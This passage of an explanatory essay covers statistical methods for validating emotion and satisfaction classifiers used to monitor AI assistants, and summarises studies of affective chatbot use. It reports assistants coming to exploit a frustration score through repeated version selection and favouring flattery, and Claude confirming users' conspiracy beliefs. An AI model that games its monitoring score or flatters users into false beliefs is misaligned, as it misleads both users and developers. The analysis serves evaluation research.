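The students judged systems they had never used, and all the sensing relied on cameras. The survey therefore can't show whether people would mind less when software analyses a message they chose to send, or mind more once they learned that it does so.

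People's dislike of emotion monitoring can affect its accuracy as well as raise ethical concerns. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that students who feel uncomfortable under observation may change their behaviour, play up to the system or deceive it. Students have a reason to look calm if they know that software reports frustration to their teacher, as do customers to sound angry if they believe it will get them to a human sooner. Since the leak, Claude Code's users have known which words it counts, so they can use those words to register a complaint or avoid them to keep from being counted.

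Suppose that half of all frustrated users write messages that look no different from anyone else's. The earlier detector caught 35 of 50 frustrated messages in 1,000. It would now catch 17.5 of the 25 messages that show frustration openly and, by chance, 2.5 of the 25 that hide it. With 20 correct alarms and the same 95 false ones, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 27% to 17%, while overall accuracy falls only from 89% to 87.5%. If outside readers supply the test labels, the developer may see no decline, because the readers will also mistake hidden frustration for calm.

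A developer could keep the scoring secret so that people continue to behave naturally, but this would deprive users of the control that the students ranked first, and it would be illegal where the AI Act's duty to inform applies. It might also work only until someone leaked the code. It is more dependable to tell users about the scoring and then collect new labels from them, including their own reports.

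## Emotion classifiers as a measure of assistants

A company can count frustrated messages without training on the count, as Anthropic does with swearing in Claude Code. This requires much less of a detector than training does, because the detector only has to give the right average over many conversations, not indicate which of two answers was better. If the developer knows how often the detector is wrong, they can correct the average. And because the assistant doesn't learn from the score, it isn't rewarded for exploiting the detector's faults.

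### Correcting a measured rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. A detector's alarms are a mixture of correct and false ones:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

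The detector in the earlier 1,000-message example had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and it flagged 13% of messages. The corrected rate is (0.13 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03/0.60 = 5%, which matches the true rate in the example.

The correction can't fix a reward, because it doesn't show which 95 of the 130 flagged messages were false alarms. Applying the same formula to every score also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

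The correction also depends on good estimates of the detector's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set (a sample with trusted labels) and reporting a confidence interval. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 random messages and finds 50 frustrated ones. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 2% to 8%. Simply counting the frustrated messages in the sample would give a narrower interval, about 3.6% to 6.4%.

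*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that uses the sample better. It takes the labelled rate and adds a fraction of the difference between the detector's rate in the full log and its rate in the sample. If 4% of the sample is labelled frustrated, and the detector flags 12% of the sample and 13% of the log, a fraction of 0.25 gives an estimate of 4 + 0.25 × (13 − 12) = 4.25%. But with a detector this weak, the interval would be only about 8% narrower than the one from simple counting.

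The detector saves much more work if the developer can reuse one calibration for later months, other groups or other models, but this requires its error rates to stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, shows how easily a study can come to depend on this assumption. It used 164 labelled pairs to correct a classifier's results on 65,704 pairs, and its intervals account for the uncertainty from the small sample. But none of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the error rates were the same for human-human pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

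Suppose that in another group of users 5% of messages are again frustrated, but the specificity is 85% because more people type curtly. The detector flags

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 17.75%

of their messages. The old correction turns this into (0.1775 + 0.90 − 1)/0.60, or about 13%. The developer would conclude that this group is more than twice as frustrated as the first, when there is no difference at all. This is a failure of measurement invariance. With the right specificity, the formula gives 5% again.

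Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because the classifier misses many real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in agents handling transactions. In one deployment the judge reported no faults, which gave almost no information about how many there were. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, even without false alarms. The paper gives this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured the judge's sensitivity per kind of fault and not per turn. Similarly, testing an emotion detector on whole conversations would not show how accurately it counts frustrated messages.

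### Choosing versions by the score

If a team chooses between versions of the assistant by the detector's score, the assistant can still come to exploit the detector, as with picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers. Averaging the score over many users won't remove the advantage of a version that flatters more.

Choosing between two versions once has little effect, since the better of two scores on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, but repeated choices add up. Suppose a team builds four versions each month, releases the one with the calmest users and develops the next four from it. The best of four scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so if the versions vary equally each month, the score will rise by about 12 standard deviations in a year. The team will then have trained the assistant on the score, even though no algorithm used it as a reward. Good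 results with users can outweigh testers' doubts, as they did when OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

A team can avoid most of this by using the score to find conversations worth investigating and choosing releases by something else.

### Affective use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used emotion classifiers only for measurement in a study of people's emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad ones check for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. If a broad classifier detects something, the system runs related narrower ones that check, for example, whether the user is seeking support or the assistant has used a pet name. None of the 25 is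 simply a question about whether the last answer frustrated the user.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples. They treat the results as descriptive statistics and accept that individual conversations may be misclassified. A small set is not enough to estimate a classifier's specificity as precisely as the prevalence correction requires, especially when the behaviour is rare.

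In part of the analysis, a conversation counted as flagged if a narrow classifier flagged any of its messages, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag 5% of five-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested an adjusted score, the chance that a fixed number of randomly chosen messages would include a flagged one. If one message in a 20-message conversation is flagged and five are chosen, the score is 0.25 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to other people's, but the overall pattern remained.

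The main log analysis covered more than three million conversations and focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Of about 6,000 such users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would have hidden.

The researchers also compared the classifiers with users' own accounts. Among about 400 users who had answered a survey and held enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. In a separate trial, people who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and people who reported more social contact showed fewer. Initial emotional dependence and problematic use showed no similar pattern, even though two of the classifiers are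 meant to detect them.

This is decent evidence that some of the classifiers pick up lasting differences between groups of users. It is weak evidence about any single conversation, because the survey measured general attitudes, and a user who thinks of ChatGPT as a friend can still be angry about its last answer.

### The four-week trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

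Phang and colleagues reported that, for a given amount of use, people assigned to either voice version did better than people assigned to text. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. I would trust the revised result more. The assigned version may have affected how long people used ChatGPT, so comparing people with equal use loses some of random assignment's protection against bias.

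The classifiers did detect differences between the conditions. For example, the engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, although users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. The trial detected no effect of the engaging voice on people's well-being, though a developer who saw only the classifier results might have expected one, good or bad. With about 327 people per mode, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects.

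People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Time spent using it correlated at −0.217 with the change in social contact. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to the chatbot.

In logs of about 400,000 earlier conversations, most classifiers were active 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned the mode at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice. A developer who compared two versions of an assistant using logs alone could similarly mistake a difference between their users for an effect of the version, even with a perfect classifier.

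### Sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning the user came for things like personal advice, counselling or company. In affective conversations with at least six user messages, it compared the sentiment of the first three user messages with that of the last three. Users' language typically became slightly more positive.

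Anthropic cautions that this analysis "captures only expressed language in single conversations, not emotional states", and that people may describe a problem negatively at first and then discuss it more neutrally, which would look like improvement even if they felt no better. People often say thank you before they leave, which could have the same effect. The six-message minimum also excludes people who gave up early.

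The definition of sentiment was deliberately narrow. Under the instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the model was to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. The instructions include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement. This measures tone consistently, but a training signal based on it could reward an assistant for drawing a reply from a user that should alarm the assistant's developer.

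Anthropic tested the sentiment classifier on public datasets. On two film-review datasets, where it only had to separate positive from negative, it correctly classified 92.4% of reviews in one and 84.1% of sentences in the other. On tweets, with neutral as a third option, its accuracy was 67.6%. Many of its disagreements with the datasets' labels arose because the labels recorded an opinion of the subject while the classifier rated the tone. These tests did not measure how often it correctly recognises the feelings of someone talking to Claude.

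The 2.9% is also uncertain. On 100 conversations that users had shared, the classifier and human raters agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Overall agreement isn't enough to correct the estimate, which requires separate rates for missed and wrongly included conversations. If the classifier found 90% of affective conversations and wrongly included 1% of the others, the true share would be 2.1%. If it wrongly included 2%, the share would be 1.0%. Affective conversations would be rare in either case, so Anthropic's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

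### High ratings for disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a reason not to rely on users' approval to check an emotion classifier. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead users to form false beliefs, let Claude make their moral judgements, or hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote messages to romantic partners that users seemed to send word for word.

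In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude wrote and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". This difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified cases of the second kind by the user's regret.

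A user's approval can reflect a harm only after the user has noticed it. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it, and even a perfectly accurate emotion classifier would give that conversation a high score.

These users may have been right to be pleased. The classifiers mostly measured potential harm, and some people may reasonably prefer to defer to an assistant. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The classification is also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings matched a human labeller's in 74% of 350 comparisons, drawn from just 50 conversations, and were within one level in 96%.

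That is accurate enough to compare large groups, but not to measure how often something very rare happens. The measured rate of severe potential for false beliefs was 0.076%. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations, about two thirds of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. To rule out an error rate that high, the researchers would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. They warn against treating their figures as precise.

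Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the full set, so it neither favoured such answers, as users apparently do, nor selected against them.

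### Estimating satisfaction with language models

Satisfaction is broader than emotion, and several recent papers use language models to estimate it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) gave a small model a memory of each user and compared its scores with people's ratings of single turns on a scale from 1 to 5. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) compared a model's ratings of whole sessions with human ratings of accuracy, clarity and satisfaction. *BoRP* (2026) predicts satisfaction from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a session, instead of prompting the model for a rating. This takes little enough computation to run on all of a product's traffic.

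| Source | What people judged | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* | Single turns | 0.36 to 0.37 (two correlations and a weighted kappa) |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which of two dialogues would please the user more | 0.34 (kappa) |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Whole sessions | 0.74 to 0.85 (Gwet's AC2) |
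| *BoRP* | Whole sessions | 0.80 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

The high figures are for whole sessions, which fits the earlier evidence that single messages are the hardest to judge. But the measures also differ: Gwet's AC2 corrects for much less chance agreement than kappa does when most ratings are the same. The two labellers in the earlier example agreed on 91% of replies. Their kappa was 0.5, but their AC2, in its simplest form with two categories, is 0.89. The table therefore doesn't show that one model is more than twice as good as another.

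Measured agreement also depends on which cases are included. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, people called 22% of comparisons a tie, but the two models did so in only 0.6% and 7.4%. Leaving out ties raised the kappa from 0.34 to 0.53, and keeping only the pairs on which both models also agreed raised it to 0.66. These higher figures are useful if the developer also ignores the other cases in practice. Otherwise, the models will often prefer one version of an assistant where people see no difference.

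### A minimum validation

Before relying on an emotion score to monitor an assistant, a developer should ask a random sample of users how they felt about the last answer, and calculate the detector's sensitivity and specificity from their replies. When frustration is rare, specificity must be measured more precisely than sensitivity. In the 5% example, an error of one percentage point in specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.6 points, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by less than 0.1. Users who ignore the question may differ from those who answer it, so the developer should also check whether the detector flags the two groups equally often. Even then, the corrected rate estimates how many users would *report* frustration, which may be fewer than felt it.

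The developer needs separate error rates for each language, age group or other population being compared. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that satisfaction models that treat all users together tend to suppress minority preferences. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within two percentage points takes about 900 calm replies from each group. If a group is too small for that, the developer can still read its conversations but shouldn't publish its frustration rate beside another group's.

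The developer should collect new self-reports after each substantial change to the assistant. If the new version makes calm users' replies shorter and lowers the classifier's specificity from 90% to 85%, the old correction will show frustration rising from 5% to 13% when it has stayed at 5%. The developer should also assign users to the old and new versions at random. In Sharma and colleagues' rating data, disempowerment potential rose after May 2025, around the release of two new Claude models. They couldn't attribute the rise to the models, partly because the people giving feedback may have changed. For example, as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

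Finally, the developer needs to measure an outcome other than mood or approval. For the student with the number sequence, it could be whether they can continue a new sequence unaided the next day. For a booking service, it could be whether the booking exists, and for personal advice, whether the user still thinks a month later that the advice was good. These outcomes arrive too late and cost too much to collect for every conversation, but a random sample is enough. With 1,000 students per version and a success rate near 50%, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The developer would notice if students' replies became calmer while they learned much less, but could miss a small loss of learning.
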